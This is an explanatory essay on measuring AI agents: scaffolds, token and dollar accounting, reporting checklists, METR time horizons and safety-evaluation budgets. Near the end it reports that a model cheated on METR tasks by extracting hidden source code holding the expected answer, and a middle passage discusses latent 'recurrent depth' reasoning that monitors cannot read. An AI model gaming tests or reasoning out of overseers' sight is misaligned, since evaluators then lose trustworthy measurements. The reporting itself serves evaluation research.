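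In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so in the adapted scaffold. In the standard one it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It beat GPT-6 Astra's best results by 7.6 points in the standard scaffold and 0.1 in the adapted one. Results from a scaffold that takes models to the top of a benchmark can no longer show which model is better, because there is almost no room left for scores to rise.

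The 7.6 points may be partly luck, because under ARC Prize's testing policy each score comes from a single run. In the standard scores, GPT-6 Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort, an oddity that more runs might explain.

### A common scaffold or each model's best?

ARC Prize argues for a common, plain scaffold because the benchmark should measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software around it. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University that supports this concern. Using a scaffold made by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on one the scaffold's makers had not prepared for. Most of the 97.1% evidently came from their preparation.

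A common scaffold also stops a company from raising its score by spending more on engineering than its rivals. Model rankings may also stay fairly stable across scaffolds. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, which found that the order of the models was stable but their scores were hard to predict. Rodionov cites a study that tested each of five models with each of five agent designs. Among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the agent design did.

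But any scaffold suits some models better than others. On AgencyBench, whether Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 won would have depended on whether the common scaffold was Anthropic's toolkit or OpenAI's. OpenAI argues that evaluators should run its models with the settings they have in its products, because nobody uses the models the way the standard scaffold did. This argument is strong when the evaluation is meant to help someone decide whether to buy a model.

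Evaluators worried about misuse have an especially strong reason to test a model in a good scaffold, since attackers will use whatever scaffold works. A low score in a plain scaffold may falsely reassure them. In one study that Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

Evaluators can test each model only in the best scaffold they have found for it, which may not be the best possible, and they don't search equally hard for every model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time horizon paper, and less on the rest. Trying more scaffolds also makes a lucky high score more likely, so evaluators need to re-validate the winning combination.

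Scaffold developers have their own incentives to report high scores. Strands Agents, an open-source project, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in its scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The two scores may come from different games, and a reader can't tell how much the developers adapted the scaffold to the games they tested it on. Freezing a scaffold before its developers see the test tasks would prevent such adaptation.

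An evaluator can often report both in a crossed table, where each column compares the models in a common scaffold and the highest score in each row is that model's best known result. On AgencyBench, the best scores are 71.3 for Opus 4.5 and 58.7 for GPT-5.2. Where a full crossed design costs too much, Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold, which is enough to show whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold.

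### When training includes the scaffold

The arithmetic so far treats the model and the scaffold as separate parts, but companies often train a model inside a scaffold. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept and long conversations summarized, as in its products. Such training puts little pressure on a model to write notes that make sense without the reasoning behind them. When the standard scaffold removes that reasoning, it tests the model in conditions it was not trained for.

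This makes it hard to say how much of the 37-point gap between Astra's two best scores is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. The adapted scaffold supplied the memory, but the model had learned to rely on it. The same scaffold might add far less to a model trained to keep good notes. ARC Prize can reasonably reply that an intelligent system should cope with an unfamiliar interface, in which case the gap reflects a real weakness in the model.

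Li and colleagues suspect that training also explains their AgencyBench results. They suggest that Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 to work with the tools and instructions in its own toolkit, and that the makers of MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 may have trained their models to work with Anthropic's toolkit too. If so, a new scaffold can look worse than an established one just because no model has been trained to use it.

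Training can also make a scaffold unnecessary. In Rodionov's study, the specialized scaffold's lead over the general one fell from 26 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to 8 with Sol at maximum. Sol may have learned to organize its own work, much as Opus 4.5 no longer needed the context resets Anthropic had built for Sonnet 4.5. But Sol scored 89.6 with the general scaffold, so the lead could not have been more than about 10 points.

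In a crossed design, the effect of training with a particular scaffold appears in the interaction between model and scaffold, mixed with other causes such as a score close to the maximum. An evaluator can test for familiarity by changing a scaffold's tool names, output format and instruction wording while keeping its logic. If Opus 4.5 kept its 20-point gain in a version of Anthropic's toolkit disguised this way, the gain would be due to the toolkit's design. If the gain disappeared, it would be mostly due to the model's practice with the original toolkit.

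## Counting and reporting what a run used

An evaluator has to decide what to count before comparing two models or two scaffolds at equal compute. Two runs can use the same number of tokens but differ more than a hundredfold in price. They can also take the same number of days when one uses a single agent and the other uses thousands.

### Raw and weighted tokens

A model handles three kinds of tokens. New input is text it processes for the first time. Cached input is text from earlier calls. The provider charges less for it because it has kept the intermediate calculations. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning.

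A raw total counts all three equally, so in a long run it consists mostly of cached input. In the earlier example of a growing context, about 96% of the tokens sent over 50 calls were repeats.

*Agent in a Bottle* uses **weighted tokens** instead:

weighted tokens = new input + 0.1 × cached input + 2 × output

Suppose run A uses 1 million tokens of new input, 20 million of cached input and 0.5 million of output. Its total is 21.5 million raw tokens, or 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 million weighted tokens. A limit of 5 million raw tokens would have stopped the run less than a quarter of the way through. Under the study's limit of 5 million weighted tokens, the run would have finished with a fifth of its budget unused.

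Run B reads less and writes more, with 2 million tokens of new input, 3 million of cached input and 2 million of output. Whether it is the larger run depends on the measure:

| Measure | Run A | Run B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tokens | 21.5 million | 7 million | a third |
| Output tokens | 0.5 million | 2 million | 4 times |
| Weighted, output counts 2 | 4 million | 6.3 million | 1.6 times |
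| Weighted, output counts 6 | 6 million | 14.3 million | 2.4 times |

The last row uses the ratios from Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 study, which roughly follow prices. No single set of weights is correct, because the ratio between input and output prices varies between models. Evaluators should therefore publish the three counts separately and let readers apply their own weights.

Counting only output tokens is simple, and resending the context doesn't inflate the count. But an agent that reads a huge codebase and writes a short fix will appear to have used almost nothing.

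The cached share also depends on the scaffold. Providers can usually reuse stored calculations only if all the text up to that point is identical, so a scaffold that edits the start of the context makes the model process all of it again. Stored calculations also expire, often within minutes. If an agent waits an hour for an experiment, the model may therefore have to process the whole context again, and a call with 100,000 tokens of context will then use 100,000 weighted tokens instead of 10,000.

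These counts are not fully comparable between models, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits a file into 10,000 tokens and another splits it into 13,000, the second model seems to do 30% more work to read the same file.

### Dollars

Measuring a run in dollars can account for everything that has a price, including experiments and tokens from several models, and allows comparison with human labor. It can also change which model looks best. In *Agent in a Bottle*, every agent had the same limit of 5 million weighted tokens, but the average cost of a run ranged from $0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $29.02 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.421 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.387 for $0.81, about a thirty-sixth of the cost, so someone paying for the runs might well choose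 it instead.

A dollar figure is usually a list price, which may not be what anyone paid. In September 2026, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play through the puzzle game Portal. The tokens would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's standard prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered them. Anthropic describes a three-day project to formalize a theorem about prime numbers as using three personal subscriptions, which gives little indication of how much compute it took. Prices also change, so a dollar figure needs to be reported with its date and the token counts.

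Companies' internal models have no list price. Anthropic used one to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic reports about 6 billion output tokens and describes the model as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, the output would have cost about $300,000.

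The input would cost extra, and Anthropic hasn't said how much there was. Carlini's agents read about fourteen tokens for every one they wrote. If the Fermat agents did the same, and input prices followed Rodionov's ratios, the total would be about $370,000 with all the input cached and $1 million with none cached. Most of it was probably cached, but Anthropic could have settled the question by reporting one more number.

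### Elapsed time

Elapsed time matters to someone with a deadline, but it doesn't show how many agents were working. In September 2026, OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem with a $1 million reward. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The search took 88 hours, much less than Carlini's two weeks, but TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. If they all worked throughout, the total was 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of agent time. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the compute cost millions of dollars.

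Elapsed time also includes waiting. The Portal run took about 24 hours, but the video with the pauses removed lasts about two hours, because the game paused while Astra was thinking. The run is therefore weaker evidence about real-time play, since the model never had to react quickly.

Even a detailed log may not show how a model spent its time. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* gives the transcript of one subagent from a mathematics run in August 2026. The subagent worked for 3 hours and 34 minutes and produced 54 messages and 53 tool calls, or about one message every four minutes. The transcript leaves out the subagent's thinking, so a reader can't easily tell how much of the time went to reasoning rather than waiting for calculations.

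### Arithmetic operations

The most direct measure of compute is the number of arithmetic operations. A language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token for every parameter it uses, so

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, and in many large models they are only a fraction of the total. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, each token takes about 200 billion operations. Run A processed 1.5 million tokens of new input and output, for about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, and run B processed 4 million, for about 8 × 10¹⁷. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention adds more operations as the context grows, even when the context is cached.

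The number of operations doesn't depend on prices, and for a given amount of text it depends little on how a company bills. But it doesn't correspond exactly to cost. An input token takes about as many operations as an output token, yet output is more expensive. A model can process its input all at once but has to write its output one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently. The larger problem is that companies rarely publish the number of active parameters, so outsiders can seldom calculate the operations for commercial models.

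### Reasoning that leaves no tokens

Token counts are a fair stand-in for operations as long as a model does a fixed amount of calculation per token. GPT-6 Astra reportedly does not. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Astra uses **recurrent depth**, also called opaque recurrence, though apparently only to a limited extent.

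An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth can run some of its layers several times before it writes the next token, which adds computation without adding tokens. Suppose 60 billion of a model's 100 billion active parameters are in the repeated layers. With one pass through those layers, a token takes 2 × (40 + 60) = 200 billion operations. With eight passes, it takes 2 × (40 + 8 × 60) = 1,040 billion, or 5.2 times as many.

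This can make a model look more efficient than it is. If the model with eight passes solved a task with half as many tokens as its predecessor, it would seem to have used half the compute but would actually have used 2.6 times as much. A model that varied the number of passes from token to token would be even harder to evaluate, because no fixed factor would convert its tokens into operations.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much this affects Astra's token counts. Astra used fewer tokens in ARC Prize's adapted scaffold than in the standard one, and that comparison is fairly reliable if the number of passes was similar in both. Comparing Astra's token counts with an older model's is less reliable.

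The quoted experts worry mainly about safety, because people can't read reasoning that never becomes text. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, fears that companies will expand the technique until models reason "entirely or almost entirely in latent space", in internal numbers instead of words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning is a core goal of the company's research. If models did come to reason in latent space to that extent, a token count would measure little more than the length of their answers and tool calls.

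The best replacement would be a count of operations that includes every pass. The developer would have to supply it, but could avoid revealing the model's size by publishing the average compute per token relative to an earlier model. Chip-hours are another option, as long as the report names the chip. An outside evaluator who has neither can use the price in dollars, since a provider that charges much less than its compute costs will lose money. Response time is a weaker check, because a response may be slow only because the servers were busy.

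### What the total leaves out

A precise count can still be incomplete, most often because it covers only the successful run. Suppose a company tries 50 open problems at $20,000 each and solves one. The successful run cost $20,000, but the company spent $1 million to get the result, and someone who spends $20,000 on another such problem should expect to fail. This is cost per success, calculated across problems instead of repeated attempts.

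In its Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI launched agents on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and "a few other high-impact problems", according to the company's explanation, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026). The compute used on the problems the agents didn't solve is part of the compute needed to find one they could solve.

Failures inside a run are different, because the run's total already includes them. The subagent above belonged to a project in which Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of a function used to study prime numbers. Claude didn't prove it, but did improve the lower bound on the share of zeros known to obey it. According to Anthropic, this took 31 million output tokens over two sessions. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't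 work and used 60 subagents to vet its approaches. Anthropic's notes on the run also list failed routes with a brief reason for each, such as "no mechanism". Few reports of long runs include this much detail about failures, and the list could help other researchers avoid the same dead ends.

The Fermat project falls between these cases. Anthropic switched to a new scaffold after its first attempts failed, and the 6 billion tokens seem to cover only the work after the switch. But the failed attempts contributed about 7% of the final proof, or roughly 700,000 lines, not counting automatically generated ones. The tokens used to write those lines are probably missing from the total.

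Reports also often leave out the cost of running experiments. METR's speedrun study included it, and it made up most of the total cost for most of the agents. In *Agent in a Bottle*, each agent could use an A100 GPU for up to 10 hours outside its token budget, and the reported costs, some as low as $0.10, seem to exclude this GPU time. At an assumed $2 an hour, the full 10 hours would cost $20, more than the average reported cost for nine of the ten models. *Agent in a Bottle* did count any calls the agent's own programs made to its model, so an agent couldn't stay within its budget by moving work into those calls.

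Models that check the work also use compute. After the 88-hour search for the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If a checker's verdicts go back to the agent, its compute is part of the run. If it only grades the finished result, its compute belongs to the evaluation, and the report should list it separately.

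Human help is the hardest item to count, because one sentence can help a run more than a week of typing. During the August run, people did little more than encourage Claude to "keep going", which a scaffold could have done automatically. In the Fermat run, the researcher Tianyi Peng also set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. That would have been harder to automate, since it takes some knowledge of the proof. But Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says people wrote no mathematics during the run beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

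Earlier human work contributed far more. The agents followed a published proof, adapted 106 files from two existing projects, and built on Lean's main library of mathematics. The run is therefore evidence about formalizing a known proof, not about finding a new one.

Even knowing that a problem is solvable can help. OpenAI says it began its effort partly because of rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those Codex sessions. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI did not answer this question but said that the model did not look up user data. If the model was trained on those sessions, the agents had more help than their prompts show.

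### What the makers of four runs disclosed

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years, mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found better ones. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The table compares what is public about the Fermat proof, the Portal run and these two results.

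| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis | Erdős unit distance | Portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 days | not disclosed | not disclosed | about 24 hours |
| Tokens or cost | about 6 billion output tokens, no dollar figure | not disclosed | not disclosed | $571 at list prices |
| Attempts | some failed, number not disclosed | not disclosed | one of a collection of problems, number not disclosed | not disclosed |
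| Human help | priorities and encouragement | a mathematician guided the approach | none, according to OpenAI | none reported |
| Compute curve | none, but a chart of theorems proved over time | none | success rate against compute | none |

The most famous result comes with the least information about compute. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a 17-million-line Lean proof that independent mathematicians verified with several proof checkers. But Grey Enlightenment, in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power the work used, and considers that amount central to what an individual could hope to do with AI.

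Readers can only guess how many output tokens the 17-million-line project used. The Fermat run used about 460 per line of its proof, and at that rate 17 million lines would take almost 8 billion. The estimate could easily be off several-fold in either direction, because it assumes that the two projects were equally wordy and leaves out the search for the proof.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes the division of labor. According to the letter, Alpöge directed the work toward combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided it to the right analogous situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16, but this is not the length of a run, because the timeline begins with a result from OpenAI and lists advances, not hours of work. Without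 a log of who proposed what, nobody can say whether Claude would have found the proof with a less expert partner.

The Erdős result is the only one of the four with a compute curve. After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of compute. This is good practice because a single success could have been luck, and repeated attempts show how likely success was. But OpenAI chose the problem for this test because a model had already solved it. With the same compute, the success rate on another open problem from the collection would therefore probably be lower. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many of the others the model failed to solve.

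Anthropic's chart of the Fermat run shows the running total of proved theorems, with about 2,100 proved on the second day, more than 10,000 in all by the sixth, and 29,511 in the final proof. Hourly token counts alongside the hourly theorem counts would have shown whether progress per token was rising or falling. The theorem count is an imperfect measure of progress, though. It fell on the seventh day only because the agents reorganized the plan, and thousands of easy theorems may be worth less than one hard one.

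The Portal run has a precise cost, but CozyBlaze reasonably says it shouldn't count as a benchmark. The model played through the game once, using a modified tool to control it, and received information about the character's position as well as screenshots. The run's 3,336 tool calls cost about 17 cents each, a figure more useful for planning a similar run than for comparing models.

### A reporting checklist

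Most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed gave no token budget, so evaluators evidently don't follow a common standard. Brown wants capability curves, and also wants benchmarks and companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic uses of large amounts of compute. These frameworks set out how companies handle dangerous capabilities.

A capability curve needs a labeled compute axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that OpenAI's launch chart for o1 seemed to show steady progress, but its compute axis was logarithmic. A reader who overlooks this will underestimate how much compute the next improvement would take.

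A report on a long run should give:

- **The setup:** the exact model, reasoning setting and scaffold, with the budget, the feedback and the rule that ended the run.
- **Tokens:** new input, cached input and output as separate totals, covering every subagent, summarizer and checker that took part.
- **Hidden reasoning:** operations or relative compute per token, if the model can vary its calculation without writing more.
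- **Money:** the cost at list prices, the date of those prices, and the cost of experiments as a separate item.
- **Time:** hours elapsed, the number of agents working at once, and roughly how long they spent waiting.
- **Attempts:** every run on the task and every other problem tried in the same effort, including the failures and what they cost.
- **Human help:** all messages sent during the run, the expertise of the people who sent them, and the earlier work the agents started from.
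- **A curve:** results at several budgets, with the units and scale of the compute axis and a mark at the budget that a serious user could afford.

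## Comparing models over time when budgets differ

An evaluator who has a capability curve for each model can compare models released a year apart, but still has to choose the budget at which to compare them. Newer models often run with larger budgets, so a rising trend may reflect those budgets as well as better models. This matters most for METR's time horizon, because people extrapolate it to predict when AI will be able to do a day's, a week's or a year's work.

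### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates. The model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt passes or fails. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, METR fits a logistic curve to these results:

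*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time *t*. The values of *h* and *s* are those that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *s* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*s*), which is always shorter than *h*.

Suppose a model has *h* = 4 hours and *s* = 1. Its chance of success on the curve is 80% for a 1-hour task, 50% for a 4-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. Real results are less smooth. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

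The formula has no term for the budget. Each attempt has a token limit and a time limit, and an attempt that reaches either one without a solution counts as a failure, just as if the model had been stuck. Suppose a tighter limit stops half of the runs that would have succeeded on 4-hour tasks but none on 1-hour tasks. Success on the 4-hour tasks falls from 50% to 25%, and a curve through the success rates at 1 and 4 hours puts the same model's 50% horizon at 2.2 hours instead of 4.

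METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, which is why it retested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with a larger token limit. Other evaluations have used much tighter limits.

### AISI's hacking tasks at two budgets

AISI estimated 80% horizons on its hacking tasks at several budgets, counting successes at each budget as a capability curve does. The table shows the results for one recent model and for the frontier (the most capable models at the time).

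| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours | 6-fold |
| Frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours | 7-fold |

At equal budgets, the frontier's horizon is only 3 to 3.5 times as long as the recent model's. Comparing the recent model at the small budget with the frontier at the large one would make the improvement look 21-fold.

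The token budget wasn't the only limit on the models. The number of tokens a task needs grows about as fast as the time a human needs for it, or a little slower, so a model limited only by its budget should manage tasks at least 20 times as long when given 20 times the tokens. The horizons grew only by a factor of six or seven, which is still a large effect.

The budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On the logarithmic scale normally used for time horizons, that means 60% more doublings in the same period. For example, if the horizon doubled twice in a year at the small budget, it would double 3.2 times at the large one, growing about ninefold instead of fourfold.

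AISI separately estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. That figure covers models since late 2024, while the 60% applies only to the past year, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable doubling time for the larger budget.

### Is progress bought with more inference?

Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that if newer models look better partly because they can use more tokens, progress may depend on spending that can't keep growing. He proposed tracking an agent's "hourly" cost, which is the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the hours the task would take a person. An agent that spends $10 on a 2-hour task costs $5 an hour, however long it runs.

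Ord read these costs off a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which showed the horizon several agents reached as spending increased. Every agent had a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost was lowest, and a later point where its curve had nearly flattened. Ord defined this later point as the one where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot and $13 an hour where its plateau began. o3 cost $40 an hour at its sweet spot and $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, compared with about $120 an hour for a human engineer. Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the start of the plateau. Ord considered this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending accounted for part of METR's trend.

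Ord acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covered only a few models, and METR seemed to have estimated OpenAI's costs from those of o1, so the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 could have been several times lower. Some agents also did not submit their answers until the budget had almost run out, which made it hard to see where their curves flattened.

Ryan Greenblatt's reply, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, applies the distinction in its title to rising costs. Larger tasks cost a model more, but they would also cost more if people did them. Only an increase relative to the human cost of the same task brings a model closer to being too expensive to use. Here is a made-up example, with human labor at $120 an hour:

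| | Task length | Human cost | Model cost | Model cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $3.60 | 3% |
| New model, same cost per hour of human work | 8 hours | $960 | $28.80 | 3% |
| New model, ten times the cost per hour | 8 hours | $960 | $288 | 30% |

In the middle row, the cost per task has risen eightfold, but the model is as good value as before, and the same kind of progress can continue. In the bottom row, another tenfold increase in the ratio of the model's cost to a person's would make the model three times as expensive as the person.

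Ord would agree with this arithmetic, since Ord's article says that if costs and task lengths both triple each year, agents cost the same relative to people. The hourly cost is the last column multiplied by $120. Ord and Greenblatt therefore disagree about which row recent progress resembles. The charts in Greenblatt's post use invented data, so they can't settle this. Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 mostly resembled the middle row, with exceptions such as the advances that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

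A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested comparing how fast costs and horizons double. If the horizon doubles every four months and the cost per task doubles every three, then after a year the horizon is 8 times longer and the cost per task is 16 times higher, so the model's cost relative to a human's doubles.

Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, later published an analysis of the ratio on its blog, using METR's data on individual runs. It estimated each run's cost from its token count and compared it with the human cost of the same task. Successful runs near each model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend across models. It also recalculated the horizons with spending capped at several fractions of human cost, from 1/4 to 1/32. The horizons had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, both without a cap and under every cap.

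The analysis convincingly explains why Ord's costs were so much higher. Ord divided the spending limit by the horizon, but most runs cost far less than the limit. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so successes on 4-hour tasks contribute to a horizon of 1.6 hours, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those tasks too. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

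The 3% figure may be too low because it counts only successful runs, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. At a 50% success rate, including failures would double the cost per success to 6% if failures cost as much as successes. If failures cost 2.5 times as much, roughly the ratio that Holmes and Schmitt found for tokens in mathematics, the cost per success would be about 10%. Including failures raised the ratios for o1 and o3 but didn't produce an upward trend. The analysis also couldn't hold the scaffold constant, although only a very large difference between scaffolds would change the conclusion.

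On METR's tasks, then, the evidence favors Greenblatt. AISI's steeper trend doesn't contradict this, because even AISI's larger budget was small compared with the cost of human work. In its earlier runs with a limit of 50 million tokens, the most expensive run cost less than $60, which is less than 4% of the $1,680 that 14 hours of human work would cost at $120 an hour.

Other results did depend on very high spending. Running o3 on one ARC-AGI puzzle cost $3,000, surely far more than a person would charge. For an open problem such as Navier–Stokes, we can't calculate the ratio of model cost to human cost, because nobody knows what a human solution would cost.

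### What to hold constant

Suppose an old and a new model have these horizons at three budgets, and that a task at the horizon uses the whole budget:

| Budget per task | Old model's horizon | New model's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| $24 | 1.5 hours | 8 hours |
| $480 | 1.5 hours | 16 hours |

At $3 each, the new model's horizon is twice as long. If each model can spend 2.5% of the human cost, the old one gets $3 for a 1-hour task and the new one gets $24 for an 8-hour task, so the horizon is eight times as long. At their plateaus, the difference is almost elevenfold, but the old model reaches its plateau at 13% of human cost and the new one at 25%. All three comparisons are correct, and each answers a different question:

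| What stays the same | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | How much more can a newer model do with the same resources? | It increasingly cuts off the longest tasks that newer models could do |
| Share of human cost | How long are the tasks that a model can do affordably? | It depends on wages and token prices, and needs a human cost |
| Score at the plateau | What is the most each model can do? | Spending can differ greatly, and some curves never flatten |

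A fixed budget suits studies of efficiency. The share of human cost is more useful to an employer deciding what to automate, and it resembles the comparison behind METR's expenditure horizon. For someone worried about a determined attacker, the more useful measure is the level at which a model's performance plateaus. METR's headline trend is closest to this last measure, since METR told Ord that it aims to run models until their performance levels off.

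The difference between a fixed budget and a fixed share probably also explains why budgets affected AISI's trend a lot and Redwood's only a little. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens becomes a smaller share of human cost as tasks get longer, so it restricts newer models more, whereas Redwood's caps grew with task length.

An evaluator can draw all three lines later by saving the token count and cost at which each run succeeded. It is best to record both figures while the models are still available. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had evaluated, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

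### What METR's tasks can still measure

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* shows that enlarging the task set can also change the trend. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

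The longest tasks remained a weak point, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, but doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

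Near this ceiling, small choices in the analysis matter. METR found that leaving out its public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because of a few machine learning tasks on which the model did very well. Solving every task shorter than 15 minutes would also have lowered the 50% horizon, to 9 hours, while nearly doubling the 80% horizon. Without the model's occasional failures on these easy tasks, the fitted curve would be steeper and would fall to 50% at a shorter task length.

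The trend is more robust than the individual horizons, at least to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats these times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, although a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

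Doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard, so even an accurate doubling time doesn't mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in earlier years may have come from models crossing this easier range.

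Cheating can make a single time horizon hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An evaluator comparing Sol with an older model needs to use the same rule for cheating and comparable budgets for both.

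In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A larger budget can't fix this, because a model that already solves nearly every task has little room to improve on them. METR's latest position, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

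METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

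## Estimating what a larger budget would reveal in safety evaluations

Trends in time horizons compare models at budgets that someone has tested. Safety evaluators have the harder job of estimating what a model could do with a larger budget than they tested, because an attacker can choose how many tokens to use. A model that fails to break into a network within 10 million tokens may succeed with a billion.

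Brown (2026), who works at OpenAI, says in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* that a safety evaluation typically has a budget below $100, and that a state could easily spend $10 million, at least 100,000 times as much. Brown calls these evaluations "broken".

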